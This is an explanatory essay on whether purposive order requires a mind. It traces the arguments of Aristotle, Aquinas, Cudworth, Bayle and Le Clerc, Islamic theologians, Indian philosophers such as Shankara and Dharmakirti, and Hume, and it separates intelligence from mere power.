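# Does purposive order require a mind? Powerful processes and intelligent agents

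## What the question asks, with a house as the example

Unlike the stones in a heap of gravel, the parts of a house, a set of teeth or a termite mound fit together to bring about a result, such as shelter or chewing. Such an arrangement has purposive order, whether or not anyone intended the result. Somebody planned the house, but on the usual modern account nobody planned the teeth and no termite planned the mound. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such order must come from a mind. A related question is what an intelligent agent has that a merely powerful process lacks. Both questions belong to teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), describes it as the study of ends, goals, functions, aims and purposes, all of which relate some means to some end.

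### Why a house exists

The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) often used a house as an example. In *Posterior Analytics*, he says that a house exists to preserve one's goods. This is one of four kinds of answer to a why-question that he recognised. The Greek word that translators render as "cause" covers anything that answers such a question, and "explanation" is often a closer translation.

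In *Physics*, Aristotle explains the four causes with everyday examples. The material cause is what a thing comes from and still consists of, as a statue consists of bronze. The formal cause is what it is to be that thing, which its definition states. The efficient cause is the source of the change, as a father is of a child. The final cause is what something is for. People walk for the sake of health, so health explains the walk. In *Metaphysics*, he applies all four causes to a house. The material cause is earth and stones, the efficient cause is the art of building or the builder, the final cause is the function the house fulfils, and the formal cause is its definition.

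The formal cause matters least here because, in a house, it is roughly the same as the final cause. *The Relation between Matter and Form in Artefacts*, a study of Aristotle's view of manufactured things, cites his definition of a house as a shelter against wind, heat and storms. This defines a house by its purpose. An empty house is still a house because it could protect belongings put there, but a ruin that can no longer shelter anything is not.

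Aristotle considers the art of building a more exact efficient cause of the house than the builder, because a man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds by virtue of that art. The same man may also be musical, but his music has no part in building the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* reads this as a deliberate move away from psychology. The art explains the product by showing which steps lead to it from the raw material, and one can describe those steps without mentioning what any particular craftsman believed or wanted.

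*The Relation between Matter and Form in Artefacts* notes, however, that the art produces things only because an artisan possesses it. So the efficient cause of a house can look like a sequence of steps or like a person who knows the sequence. Much of the later argument about order and mind concerns whether the right steps could happen in the right order without anyone who knows them.

### The wall and its materials

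In *Physics* II.9, Aristotle considers an account of a wall that leaves out both the builder and the wall's purpose, which is shelter. On this account, heavy things sink and light things rise by themselves. Stone is the heaviest material in the wall, so the stones and foundations take the lowest place. Earth is lighter and settles above them, and wood, the lightest, ends up on top. The wall therefore forms by necessity. The account describes the layers fairly well, since an ordinary Greek house had stone footings, mud-brick walls and a timber roof.

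Aristotle accepts that stones are heavy and that the wall could not come about without such materials. But he says it comes about to shelter and guard certain things, and because of its materials only in the sense in which anything depends on its matter. He picked a case in which the rival account looks silly, since everyone has watched walls go up. He wanted to apply the lesson to the bodies of animals, which earlier natural philosophers had explained in the same way.

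The reply is brief and doesn't say exactly what is wrong with the explanation by weight. One problem is that weight explains the layers and very little else. A flood that swept stones, mud and logs down a valley might drop the stones first and leave the logs on top, but the deposit would have no doorway and would keep someone dry only by luck. *Hypothetical and Simple Necessity in Aristotle's Physics II.9* identifies a second problem, which is that stones and timber have many properties, some of them irrelevant to the wall. Without considering the goal of shelter, we have no principled way to pick out the properties that matter.

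Bricks and stones are still necessary if there is to be a house. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, and the hypothesis is the end, in this case the house. Simple necessity is unconditional. Olesiak (2015), in *Nature and Necessity in Aristotle's Physics*, traces this second kind to what Aristotle took to be the primary meaning of "necessary", which is what cannot be otherwise. Olesiak also attributes to the earlier natural philosophers the view that materials acting with simple necessity are enough to produce a whole organism.

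If there is a house, there must have been materials, but materials can exist without ever becoming a house, as when bricks sit in a yard for years. Aristotle gives a longer chain of requirements for a saw. Sawing is a certain kind of dividing, which requires teeth of a certain kind, which must be made of iron. This reasoning works back from the end to the material, while the toolmaker works forward from the material. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle states the general rule that a future result, such as a house or a healthy body, requires the earlier steps, but they do not make it inevitable. *Aristotle's Biology* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes how he applied this to living things: a finished animal requires its developing parts, but those parts do not necessitate the finished animal.

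Scholars disagree about how much of this is in the wall passage. W. D. Ross, in his 1936 edition of the *Physics*, took the contrast there to be about direction, that is, whether the wall requires the conditions or the conditions force the wall. *Hypothetical and Simple Necessity in Aristotle's Physics II.9* rejects that reading and holds that the natures of the stones push towards the wall in both accounts, which differ only in whether anyone supposes a goal. The rule in *On the Parts of Animals* is clearly about direction, which favours Ross on the doctrine in general, if not on this passage. Under either reading, the weight of the stones is still part of the explanation.

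The "must" needs qualifying, because people also build houses of timber, felt and snow, so no particular material is strictly necessary. *The Relation between Matter and Form in Artefacts* describes the relation as many-to-many, meaning that one kind of object can come from several materials and one material can become several kinds of object. Shelter strictly requires something that stands up and keeps the weather out, and bricks are one way to provide that.

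A thing can have both a purpose and a mechanism. Aristotle says that light shines through a lantern because fine particles necessarily pass through wider pores, and also to save us from stumbling. His optics is obsolete, but the two kinds of explanation are still compatible. Discovering the complete mechanism by which teeth grow would not by itself show that teeth have no purpose, and the usefulness of teeth does not show that anything besides that mechanism produced them.

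### What the builder has that the bricks do not

Final causes can seem to require the future to act on the past, since the shelter comes after the digging and bricklaying it supposedly explains. Tugby thinks this old complaint rests on a misunderstanding. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to act on the past. Likewise, a house abandoned at the foundations was still being built as a shelter.

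With a house, something that can do the causing is also present from the start. Aristotle writes that the builder begins by forming a definite picture of the house and holds to it as the reason for each later step. For this question, then, a mind is something that represents an outcome before it exists and uses the representation to choose what to do. A blueprint in a drawer is not a mind in this sense because, although it represents a house that does not exist yet, it doesn't choose anything. The definition doesn't require consciousness, so something could have a mind in this sense and feel nothing.

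### Function, aim and representation

"Does purposive order require a mind?" combines three questions: whether the order has a function, whether some process reliably aims at that order, and whether the process represents what it aims at. For a house, the answer to all three is yes, so it is easy to miss that they are different questions.

In biology, something can have a function without having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only activities and processes, or the animals engaged in them, pursue goals. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial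 lamps show that the plankton respond to light, so their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha suggests it is more likely something like escape from predators, but keeps the point that the plankton track light and benefit from something else that goes along with it.

To explain what makes a process aim at an end rather than merely reach it, Okasha goes back to an answer that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave in 1977. In Nagel's account, a goal-directed system can reach its end from several starting points and by several routes, and it adjusts internally when something knocks it off course. His example was the human body, which holds the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. But a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Nagel did not want to count marbles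 as goal-directed, so he had to add a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure.

A result can also be useful when nothing aimed at it. Aristotle imagines a tripod that falls and happens to land on its feet. It can then serve as a seat, although it did not fall for that purpose.

Representing a result is also different from aiming at it. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog, but Nagel saw nothing in the tadpole that resembles a belief or a desire about frogs. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved genetic program encodes the goal of such a process. That sounds closer to a representation, but even Mayr kept a separate category, "purposive behaviour", for animals that have a mental representation of what they are after. Under the definition of mind above, an encoded goal would count only if something used it to choose among actions. Anyone who concludes that a mind made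 an arrangement because the arrangement is useful has therefore moved from function to representation, and needs reasons to think both that a process aimed at the result and that the process represented it.

### Three things that "powerful" can mean

Intelligence here means skill at reaching many ends in many settings with limited resources. "Powerful" can mean at least three other things.

A hurricane is powerful because it exerts enormous force. It can take the roof off a house in seconds, but the wind blows the same way whether the roof lands in a field or on the road, and no outcome would count as a failure for the storm. Intelligence often requires very little force, as when someone opens a heavy door with the right key.

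Natural selection is the process by which heritable variations that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common. It is powerful in that it reliably reaches improbable outcomes, such as a working eye, which parts thrown together at random would practically never form. Some researchers express this kind of power in bits, according to how unlikely an equally good outcome would be by chance. Selection differs from intelligence in that it keeps the variants that do well without predicting which ones will, and it may go through a vast number of organisms to reach an outcome. It may not aim at that outcome either. According to Okasha, Darwinism obliges us to deny that evolution itself has a goal, while allowing that the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways.

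A rich ruler's power comes from commanding resources. The ruler can have a palace built without knowing how to lay bricks. Unlike the storm, the ruler has a mind and may have pictured the palace in advance, but most of the skill belongs to the architects and masons. If the treasury ran out, the ruler might be unable to build even a shed, while a good mason with a few tools still could. Comparing two people's intelligence requires holding their means roughly equal, which is why limited resources are part of the definition.

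### The possible answers

"Require" can be meant very strongly or moderately. If it means that no mindless process could conceivably produce the order, then one lucky rockfall that left a weatherproof hut would show that huts don't require a mind. The disagreement is mostly about what can produce such order regularly.

The strictest view is that purposive order always needs a mind at work on it. Plato, Aristotle's teacher, came close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, he treated the universe and every living being in it as artefacts, with a divine craftsman as the source of all motion.

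A weaker position is that there must be a mind somewhere in the history of the order. An automatic loom weaves a patterned cloth with nobody guiding the threads, but people designed the loom and chose the pattern. Someone who holds this view can accept that mindless processes produce any amount of order, but will still ask where those processes came from.

Someone could also hold that order never needs a mind. They would accept that builders plan and build houses, but would say that for any arrangement, however intricate, some mindless process could also produce it fairly reliably.

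Or the answer may depend on the kind of order. Aristotle, who thought that nature works towards ends without deliberating, made a roughly similar distinction among the products of human intelligence. He said that a house or a statue never comes about by chance or necessity, whereas health sometimes comes about by chance. Someone who takes this view has to say which kinds of order require a mind. That might depend on how intricate the arrangement is, on whether the process could fail many times before succeeding, or on whether it had to succeed in conditions it had never met before.

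## Can something act for an end without thinking?

Aristotle thought that something can act for an end without thinking. In *Physics* II.8, he argues that teeth, leaves and spiders' webs come about for the sake of something, even though nobody planned them. He first presents a good argument against this view.

### The rain and the teeth

The opponents reason as follows:

1. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools, turns to water and comes down. Corn grows as a result, but the rain doesn't fall in order to make it grow, any more than it falls in order to spoil a crop on the threshing-floor.
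2. Teeth might come up in the same way. Material processes make the front teeth sharp and the molars broad, and it is a coincidence that sharp teeth tear food and broad ones grind it.
3. Creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived. The others perished, and such creatures still do.
4. So the usefulness of an animal's parts does not show that they came about for that use.

The idea about survival comes from Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, who imagined early creatures with mismatched parts, among them cattle with human faces. He was not a consistent opponent of design. Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, points out that Empedocles also made Love one of the two forces that shape the world, and compared the cause of living things to skilled painters mixing their colours. Aristotle takes up only the part of the theory that needs no maker. His reply continues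 the steps:

5. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
6. Nothing that comes about by chance does so. People put frequent rain in summer down to coincidence, but not frequent rain in winter.
7. Such things are either coincidences or for an end.
8. So teeth are for an end, and since everyone agrees that teeth come about by nature, some natural things come about for an end.

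For Aristotle, a chance result is one that somebody might well have aimed at, but that came about as a side effect and does not usually come about that way. In his example, a man who is collecting money for a feast goes somewhere for another reason and happens to get his money there. He would have gone for the money if he had known he could get it there. If he usually went there when he was collecting, nobody would call it chance.

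The weak point in the reply is step 7, the claim that a regular result must be either a coincidence or for an end. Aristotle himself uses winter rain, which is regular, as an example of something that is not a coincidence. By his own reasoning, it should then fall for an end, presumably to make the corn grow, which his opponents treated as obviously false. Scholars still disagree about whether he accepted this and believed in purposes that span the whole of nature. The alternative is a third possibility, that some things happen regularly because they have to. This possibility was available to Aristotle, since three chapters earlier he says that chance is not the cause of what happens by necessity and always.

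The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the argument more charitably, as an attempt to explain why teeth regularly grow in the way the animal needs. Material necessity may explain the growth, but it leaves the fit with the animal's needs as a coincidence that recurs in animal after animal. On this reading, Aristotle offers the final cause as the best explanation of that fit and does not claim to have proved that there are ends in nature.

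This argument is better but still has a gap. Suppose a potter's mould has an accidental dent, and every jug from it comes out with a lip that pours well. The lip is regular and useful, and the mould explains it completely. The only coincidence happened when the mould got its dent. Aristotle's opponents could likewise say that teeth first suited food by luck and that something has been copying them ever since.

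To say this, they would need something that does what the mould does, and Empedocles, at least as Aristotle reports him, doesn't have it. Survival explains why the badly made creatures are gone, but not why the offspring of the well-made ones resemble their parents. Aristotle argues that seed must have come before animals, and that a given seed produces an olive or a man, not just anything. He also asks, mockingly, whether there were once vines with the heads of olive trees. His argument is a serious objection to Empedocles, but less so to Darwin, who combined survival with inheritance.

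### A house made by nature

Aristotle has a further argument, from the order in which things come about:

9. When a process has a completion, the earlier steps are for the sake of it.
10. If nature made houses, it would make them in the same way as builders now do, and if art made natural things, it would make them as nature does.
11. The steps of building are for the sake of the house, so the steps of a natural process are also for the sake of its completion.

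The order of steps alone proves little. A roof needs walls to rest on, so the walls have to come first, whoever or whatever builds the house. Two processes might therefore share an order only because their later steps depend on the earlier ones.

Aristotle adds, however, that art partly imitates nature and partly completes what nature cannot finish. The historian of philosophy David Sedley explains how this helps in a 2007 book, which Heller's *David Sedley, Creationism & Its Critics in Antiquity* quotes at length. Medicine aims to help the body regain its health. If the doctor only assists a healing process already under way, then that process was already directed at health, and the doctor took the goal over from nature. This is persuasive for healing, but it doesn't work for every craft. A miller also uses something that nature started, the flow of a river, but nobody thinks the river flows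 in order to grind corn.

Aristotle regards deformed births as failures of the same sort as a scribe's misspelling or a doctor's wrong dose. Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, explains the reasoning in his commentary on the *Physics*: if an art had no particular end, nothing it produced would be an error. That is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Empedocles could reply that a calf with two heads is a failure only relative to the interests of farmers and calves, and that nothing in the process was directed at avoiding it.

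Aristotle's most effective examples are probably the animals. He says that swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without art or deliberation, and that people wonder whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty. He then moves gradually to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for food. Someone could accept that swallows act for an end without deliberating and still deny that roots do. But an opponent who says that all purposes come from thinking has to say either that the spider thinks or that its web is not for catching anything, and both claims are hard to accept.

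### "Art does not deliberate"

The obvious objection is that builders think about what they are doing and roots do not. Broadie (2009), in *Nature and craft in Aristotelian teleology*, describes a once-common complaint that Aristotle used purposes to explain things that mostly had no psychology to support them. Aristotle anticipates this objection, saying it is absurd to deny that there is a purpose because we don't see the agent deliberating. He adds that "art does not deliberate". If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. He thinks nature is most like a doctor who treats himself, because the skill is inside the thing it changes.

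Aristotle's remark about art is puzzling because doctors plainly need to deliberate to do their job well, as Coope and Sattler note in *Introduction*. Aquinas took Aristotle to be talking about expertise. On this reading, a craftsman deliberates only where he is uncertain, so a practised writer doesn't consider how to form each letter, and a harpist who deliberated over every string would look like a beginner.

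Sedley objects that this idealised craftsman appears nowhere else in Aristotle, who regularly describes crafts in terms of deliberation. Sedley relies instead on Aristotle's view that the most exact efficient cause of a house is the art of building. This art is the form of the house in the builder's soul, and the form does not deliberate, even though the builder may. In the same way, the form of a pig, present in the father and then in the growing piglet, brings about an adult pig without deliberating.

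Johansen's reading is closer to Aquinas's. Johansen thinks a craft comes with set methods, so practitioners deliberate only about how to apply them. A baker doesn't normally work out how to make bread, though she may consider how much longer to let the dough rise on a cold day.

Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, sides with Sedley but says his reading raises another problem. A critic could agree that the builder's craft doesn't deliberate and still argue that building is purposive only because the builder thinks. Coope answers that, for Aristotle, the craft makes the production purposive, as a thing's nature makes its growth purposive. In both cases the purpose comes from something that doesn't deliberate. She ends by noting that many intentional actions involve no craft, which is a difficulty for Aristotle. For example, someone who crosses town to visit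 a sick friend acts for an end, but that end doesn't come from a craft.

Broadie argued in a 1987 article that Aristotle's comparison of nature with craft can work without psychology, but only with a barely recognisable notion of craft. *Unseating the Craftsman* (2023) defends Aristotle by arguing that nature should be compared with the art itself, which is stable and reliable in a way that individual craftsmen, with their quirks, are not. Nature is reliable too, so the art is the better match.

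Even if Sedley and Coope are right about what Aristotle meant, the remark does not prove as much as he needed. Deliberating is only one thing that minds do. An expert can picture the result in advance and use that picture to choose each step without weighing alternatives. The harpist is not deliberating, but she has learned the piece. Every known art of building has existed in someone's mind. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would be an art without a mind, but that example is imaginary. The real examples, such as roots and teeth, are the ones in dispute.

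The philosopher David Charles raised another difference. An agent that is aware of its goal can notice that circumstances have changed and reach the goal in another way, whereas a natural process may carry on as before. Johansen replies that craft is nearer to nature than to other kinds of action in this respect, because a craftsman reproduces the same general form by the same regular steps. That describes baking bread better than building houses, since builders who run out of stone can switch to brick because they know what the wall is for.

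### Aquinas and the archer

Aquinas agreed with Aristotle that nature acts for ends without deliberating, but differed over what this implies. His *Summa Theologica* (part I, question 2, article 3) gives five short arguments for the existence of God, known as the Five Ways. The Fifth Way starts from natural bodies, which lack intelligence but always or nearly always act in the same way, so as to obtain the best result. Aquinas infers that they reach their ends by design and not by luck. But a thing that lacks intelligence cannot move towards an end unless something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and "this being we call God".

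Owens (2020), in *Aquinas’ Fifth Way*, explains why the comparison is appealing. If arrows hit a target almost every time, we conclude that an intelligent archer is shooting them. According to Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas’s Fifth Way*, Aquinas uses "best result" to mean only what is fitting for a thing of that kind in its circumstances. For example, human feet are good for walking, although people are not the fastest animals.

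Weigel also points out that Aquinas does not defend the Fifth Way's crucial premise there, that a thing without knowledge needs a knower to direct it. He finds several reasons for it in Aquinas's other writings, one being that an agent, by which Aquinas means any efficient cause, must be set on a particular effect, or it would not do one thing rather than another. An oak, for example, produces acorns rather than apples. A rational agent can set itself on an effect by deciding, but an oak doesn't know what an end is, so something else must have set it.

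This reason seems too weak. A stone's weight is enough to make it fall rather than rise, and it is not obvious that anyone had to choose that. In the century after Aquinas, William of Ockham held that final causes explain only voluntary actions, not what natural things do.

Aquinas gives a stronger reason in his *Disputed Questions on Truth*. Heat breaks things down, which is helpful only if the process stops at a certain point. Nothing about heat as such makes it stop there. If there were only material and efficient causes, he says, all the usefulness in the world would be due to chance. This is Aristotle's argument about teeth again, and it has the same gap, because it leaves out any alternative to chance and direction.

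The remaining reason is that an acorn can hardly be guided by an oak that does not exist yet. Aquinas thinks that the end must already exist in some mind, and that only an intellect can order means to ends, because only an intellect can grasp how they are related. Aristotle would have said that the form of the oak already exists in the parent tree, which has no intellect.

Even if every unthinking thing needs a director, it also doesn't follow that they all have the same one, just as the arrows in a battle don't all come from the same archer. Weigel suggests that Aquinas had in mind a further argument he gives elsewhere, that things with contrary natures could not form a single order unless a single being had ordered them.

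The image of the arrow can mislead, because an archer imposes the arrow's direction from outside, whereas Aquinas held that an oak's tendency to produce acorns belongs to what an oak is. He gives a better image in his commentary on the *Physics*, where he alters Aristotle's example of the ship. Nature, he writes, is a divine art that God has put into things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to move themselves into the shape of a ship.

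Aristotle imagined the art of shipbuilding in the wood, and Aquinas in effect goes further by asking who put it there. In another remark from his commentary, quoted in Berquist's *Finality in Nature in Aristotle's Physics II, Chapter 8*, Aquinas says that the thesis that nature acts for ends matters for the question of providence, and he repeats the comparison with the arrow. Aquinas therefore took the chapter to support belief in a divine governor. But Aristotle's own god, as Sedley describes him, spends eternity in contemplation and neither made the world nor runs it.

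### Cudworth's unconscious builder

In *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth went further than Aquinas by naming the builder inside nature. He proposed that God works through a "plastic nature", in the old sense of "plastic" as moulding or forming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021) describes it as an immaterial force that pervades material things and regulates life processes without being aware of what it does. Cudworth considered it a faint copy of the divine mind.

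Cudworth thought that matter moving by mechanical rules could not explain life or the harmony of nature. But he also did not want God to attend personally to every blade of grass, so he proposed an unconscious agent that acts on God's behalf. This also helped to explain why things go wrong, since the agent is only a faint copy of a mind and can make mistakes, which Cudworth called "bungles".

Cudworth claimed Aristotle's support and also used the shipbuilding example. In a definition that the University of Rochester quotes, plastic nature is "Art itself acting immediately on the matter as an inward principle". A human shipwright, by contrast, has to work on the timber from outside.

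Cudworth's plastic nature caused trouble because he meant the book to refute atheism. One kind of atheist he listed, the "Cosmo-plastic" kind, took the world to be something like an enormous plant, with a plastic nature that ordered the whole without conscious reason. This plastic nature played much the same role as Cudworth's, but it had no God above it.

Readers on the Continent knew Cudworth mainly through Jean Le Clerc, a Swiss-Dutch pastor and journalist. *The Cambridge Platonists in Continental Europe* (Bianchi, 2019) describes how Le Clerc published French summaries of English books and used Cudworth's ideas in a quarrel with the French philosopher Pierre Bayle that had begun over the problem of evil. Bayle replied that Cudworth's plastic natures helped atheists. Christians had argued that an orderly world needs a maker who knows what he is doing, because a thing without knowledge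 cannot produce order. If things without knowledge produce order all the time, as Cudworth claimed, an atheist could say that nature does it unaided.

Le Clerc answered that plastic natures are God's instruments. God made them, gave them their power to form plants and animals, and directs their work, so the order they produce still comes from a mind. An atheist who also believes that unconscious natures form living things, he argued, cannot explain where they got that ability.

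Bayle was not satisfied, and he had a fair point. If God directs every movement of a plastic nature, it is only a tool, and God is once again attending to each blade of grass. If the plastic nature does the building itself, then something can produce order without knowing what it is doing, which is all the atheist wanted Le Clerc to admit.

Le Clerc could accept that without being an atheist. But he would have to replace the old premise, that nothing without knowledge can produce order, with a new one, that nothing without knowledge can have the power to produce order unless a mind gave it that power. Experience gave the old premise some support, since a heap of bricks never turns into a house. It gives the new one much less, because people see acorns grow into oaks but have never seen anyone give acorns the power to do so.

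### Original and borrowed direction

A thing's direction towards an end is borrowed if the thing has it only because a mind gave it, and original if it does not depend on any mind in this way. An arrow in flight has borrowed direction. So do Aquinas's timbers and Cudworth's plastic nature, even though their direction works from inside them. Therefore, even if a process is self-contained, as the growth of a tree seems to be, its direction may still be borrowed. A clock, for example, runs by itself once someone has made and wound it.

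Aristotle thought the direction in living things was original, but one of his reasons no longer holds. He believed that the world had no beginning and that animals of each kind had always existed. On this view, every pig got its form from an earlier pig, so there was never a first pig whose form needed some other explanation. Aquinas and Cudworth believed in a creation, so they had to explain where the first pig got its form. Anyone who accepts, on scientific grounds, that there was once no life on Earth faces the same question.

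But a beginning does not by itself show that the direction came from a mind. Aquinas thought it must have because he saw chance as the only alternative, and Cudworth thought so because he held that mind comes first in the order of nature. Neither showed that an unthinking process could not give direction to things that had none. If such a process exists, roots and teeth could have ends that no mind gave them, but otherwise Le Clerc was right to ask where the unconscious builders got their skill.

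## Arguing from a well-ordered work to a knowing maker

Bayle and Le Clerc disagreed about what a thing without knowledge could produce. People more often start with a finished work and ask what kind of maker, if any, produced it. Muslim theologians of the tenth and eleventh centuries examined this reasoning closely. They drew one conclusion from the fact that something was made and another from the fact that it was made well.

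### Made, and made well

The theologian al-Ash'ari, who died in about 936, begins with human growth. WikiShia's *Teleological Argument* reports his observation that a person in the most complete form was once only sperm and then a clinging mass. In *Kitab al-Luma*, he adds that a man at the height of his strength cannot make himself a new limb, so he could hardly have made his limbs before he had any. Al-Ash'ari concludes that something else must have taken him from stage to stage. He compares this with the crafts, where only a fool would put down raw cotton and wait for it to become a garment without a weaver, or stand on an empty site and wait for clay to pile itself up into a palace.

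From this he concludes that there is a maker with power. To show that the maker also has knowledge, he points to the quality of the work. A person who has never learned to weave cannot produce patterned brocade, and the human body is much more intricate than brocade.

Abd al-Jabbar, a theologian of the rival Mu'tazilite school who died in 1025, spelled out the steps. A commentary that preserves his teaching, *Sharh al-Usul al-Khamsa*, compares two people who are otherwise alike. If only one can perform an action, the difference between them is power. If both can move a pen, but one writes an orderly page and the other scribbles, both have the power to make marks, so the writer must also have knowledge.

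Comparing writers with scribblers is a sensible way to find out what the scribbler lacks, but it does not show that only knowledge can make a work orderly. Bees build regular six-sided cells more neatly than most people could draw them freehand, without having learned geometry. A theologian could reply, as Le Clerc did about plastic natures, that the knowledge belongs to whoever made the bee, but the comparison does not support that claim.

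The Mu'tazilites used "power" to mean the ability of a living agent to act or refrain from acting. A flood that flattens a village would not have power in this sense. So even their weaker conclusion, that the world has a powerful maker, implies that the maker is something like an agent.

Erlwein (2016), in *Arguments for the Existence of God in Classical Islamic Thought*, argues that the theologians and philosophers of this period took God's existence for granted, rather than trying to prove it, and argued about what God is like. WikiShia likewise says that the early argument from the excellence of creation served to prove some of God's attributes. If that is right, the inference to knowledge had to establish less than it does in modern debates. An intricate pattern in a cloth is good evidence of a skilled weaver if we already know that somebody wove it, but otherwise the pattern also has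 to show that there was a weaver. However, al-Ash'ari's remark about waiting for clay to become a palace looks like the more demanding kind of argument, whatever he meant it to prove.

A later Ash'arite, al-Juwayni, argued from the world's arbitrary features instead. The Leiden Arabic Humanities Blog's *philistine mutakallimīn* sets out the reasoning. Things could have differed in size, shape, number or direction of motion, and whatever could have been otherwise needs an agent to settle it one way. So the world has a maker who chose this arrangement over the alternatives.

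The philosopher Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), known in Europe as Averroes, attacked this argument in his *Kashf*. People who don't know a craft, he says, think that most features of its products could easily have been different, while the craftsman sees that they are necessary or at least for the best. If any arrangement would have done equally well, the actual one shows no wisdom. The colour of a house's door may show that somebody made a choice, but not that anyone knew how to build. The position of the roof does suggest that knowledge, because a roof anywhere else would be useless. So the features that best support an inference to a free choice are poor evidence of knowledge.

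Ibn Rushd accepted an inference from an object's usefulness to a maker. He says that someone who finds a stone with the right shape, size and position for a seat concludes that a person made it and put it there. Aristotle's tripod, which became a seat by falling, shows how that conclusion could be wrong. An accident might well produce one such seat, but it would not produce a row of them facing a stage.

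### Milk, palaces and anthills

Some centuries earlier, philosophers in India had disagreed about whether unconscious things could work for an end. The Samkhya school divided reality into inactive, conscious spirits and an unconscious nature that does everything, but held that nature works for the spirits' eventual release. The *Samkhyakarika*, a summary of the school's teaching from about the fourth or fifth century, defends this in verse 57 by comparing nature to milk, which is unconscious yet flows for the growth of the calf.

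Shankara, a philosopher of the Vedanta school whom historians usually place in the eighth century, replied in his commentary on the *Brahma Sutra* (II.2.1–3) that only intelligent workmen make houses, palaces, couches and pleasure gardens. No one has ever seen stones and clods of earth arrange themselves into such things, and clay takes the shape of a pot only when a potter works it. He concluded that unconscious nature could not have arranged the world, which is far more elaborate than any palace. He added that unconscious things don't even start moving towards an end by themselves, since a chariot stands still until something like a horse pulls it.

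Shankara denies that milk is a counterexample. He says the cow is a conscious animal whose affection for her calf makes the milk flow, while the calf's sucking draws it out. Samkhya philosophers also pointed to water, which flows of its own accord for people's benefit. Shankara answers that water depends on sloping ground and, according to scripture, on a ruler within it. He adds that milk and water are among the things in dispute, so his opponents cannot use them as evidence.

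He was partly right about the cow. When a calf sucks, nerves carry a signal to the cow's brain, which releases oxytocin, a hormone that makes the udder squeeze out milk. The sight or sound of the calf sometimes starts the process too. But this is a reflex that would work just as well in a cow that had no wish for her calf to grow.

Setting aside the disputed cases is also somewhat unfair. It rules out any apparently mindless process that produces useful results, leaving only examples such as houses and chariots, which were bound to favour Shankara. A Samkhya philosopher could even have disputed the houses, because Samkhya holds that the intellect is itself a product of unconscious nature. On that view, a workman's planning of a palace is an activity of unconscious nature.

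Shankara did not think such reasoning could establish the existence of the divine by itself, since he relied on scripture for that. He used the example of the workmen mainly to show that Samkhya was wrong. Nyaya philosophers went further and argued that the world must have an intelligent maker because, like a pot, it is an arrangement of parts.

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti had already answered this type of argument, probably in the seventh century. In his *Pramanavarttika*, he says that if we may infer a maker from any arrangement, then an anthill must be the work of a potter, since it is shaped clay and potters shape clay. The example is stronger because the Sanskrit word for an anthill also covers termite mounds, which thousands of termites build. Someone who reasoned from pots would correctly conclude that something had built the mound, but would wrongly conclude that the builder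 was a potter.

Dharmakirti also says that people may infer a maker from a certain kind of arrangement if they have found that this kind appears when such a maker is at work and not otherwise. The mistake is to treat pots and mountains as the same kind of thing because the word "arrangement" applies to both. Smoke is greyish and comes from fire, he notes, but it would be silly to infer a fire from anything greyish.

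It is hard to decide how closely something must resemble known artifacts before we can infer that it had a maker. An archaeologist who digs up a stone tool of an unknown type still concludes that someone made it, and she is usually right. She could not draw that conclusion if only exact matches counted. But she knows that people chip stone, what chipped edges look like and what they are good for, while nobody has comparable knowledge about the making of mountains.

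### Hume's house and tree

The best-known criticism of the inference is in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, published posthumously in 1779. The character Cleanthes, who defends the inference, describes the world as a great machine made up of smaller machines, whose parts fit together with an accuracy that astonishes everyone who studies them. He says that means suit ends throughout nature as they do in the things people make, only much better. He concludes that since the effects are alike, their causes must be alike too, so the maker of nature has something like a human mind, though a far greater one.

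Another character, Philo, replies that when we see a house, we are certain it had a builder because we have seen that kind of thing come from that kind of cause. He says the universe is not much like a house, so we can only guess that its cause is somewhat similar. Thought is also only one of many causes in the universe, along with heat, cold, attraction and repulsion, and we have observed it only in a small part of the whole. Philo questions whether we can infer the origin of the whole from that part, and compares this to trying to learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow.

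A Level Philosophy and Religion's *The Teleological (design) argument* illustrates the general point with fire and dry ice, which give off similar-looking smoke for different reasons. The example is close to Dharmakirti's warning about grey things, although nothing suggests that Hume had heard of him.

Cleanthes thinks the likeness is closer than Philo admits. The steps of a staircase are plainly there for human legs to climb, and human legs are just as plainly suited to walking and climbing. He concedes that the inference is a little less certain for legs. This is a better argument than comparing the universe to a house, because in both a leg and a staircase, the size and placement of the parts make sense only in view of a use. If Cleanthes had argued from legs and eyes alone, Philo's complaint that the universe is a poor match for a house would have had much less force.

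Philo also objects that nobody has ever watched a world being made, so we have no experience to judge from. The philosopher Richard Swinburne answered in 1968 that cosmologists draw well-supported conclusions about the universe even though they have only one to study. That seems right, so the uniqueness of the universe cannot settle the matter. But Cleanthes has only the minds of humans and animals to go on, and none of them has ever made a leg, whereas cosmologists work from laws they can test on many smaller things.

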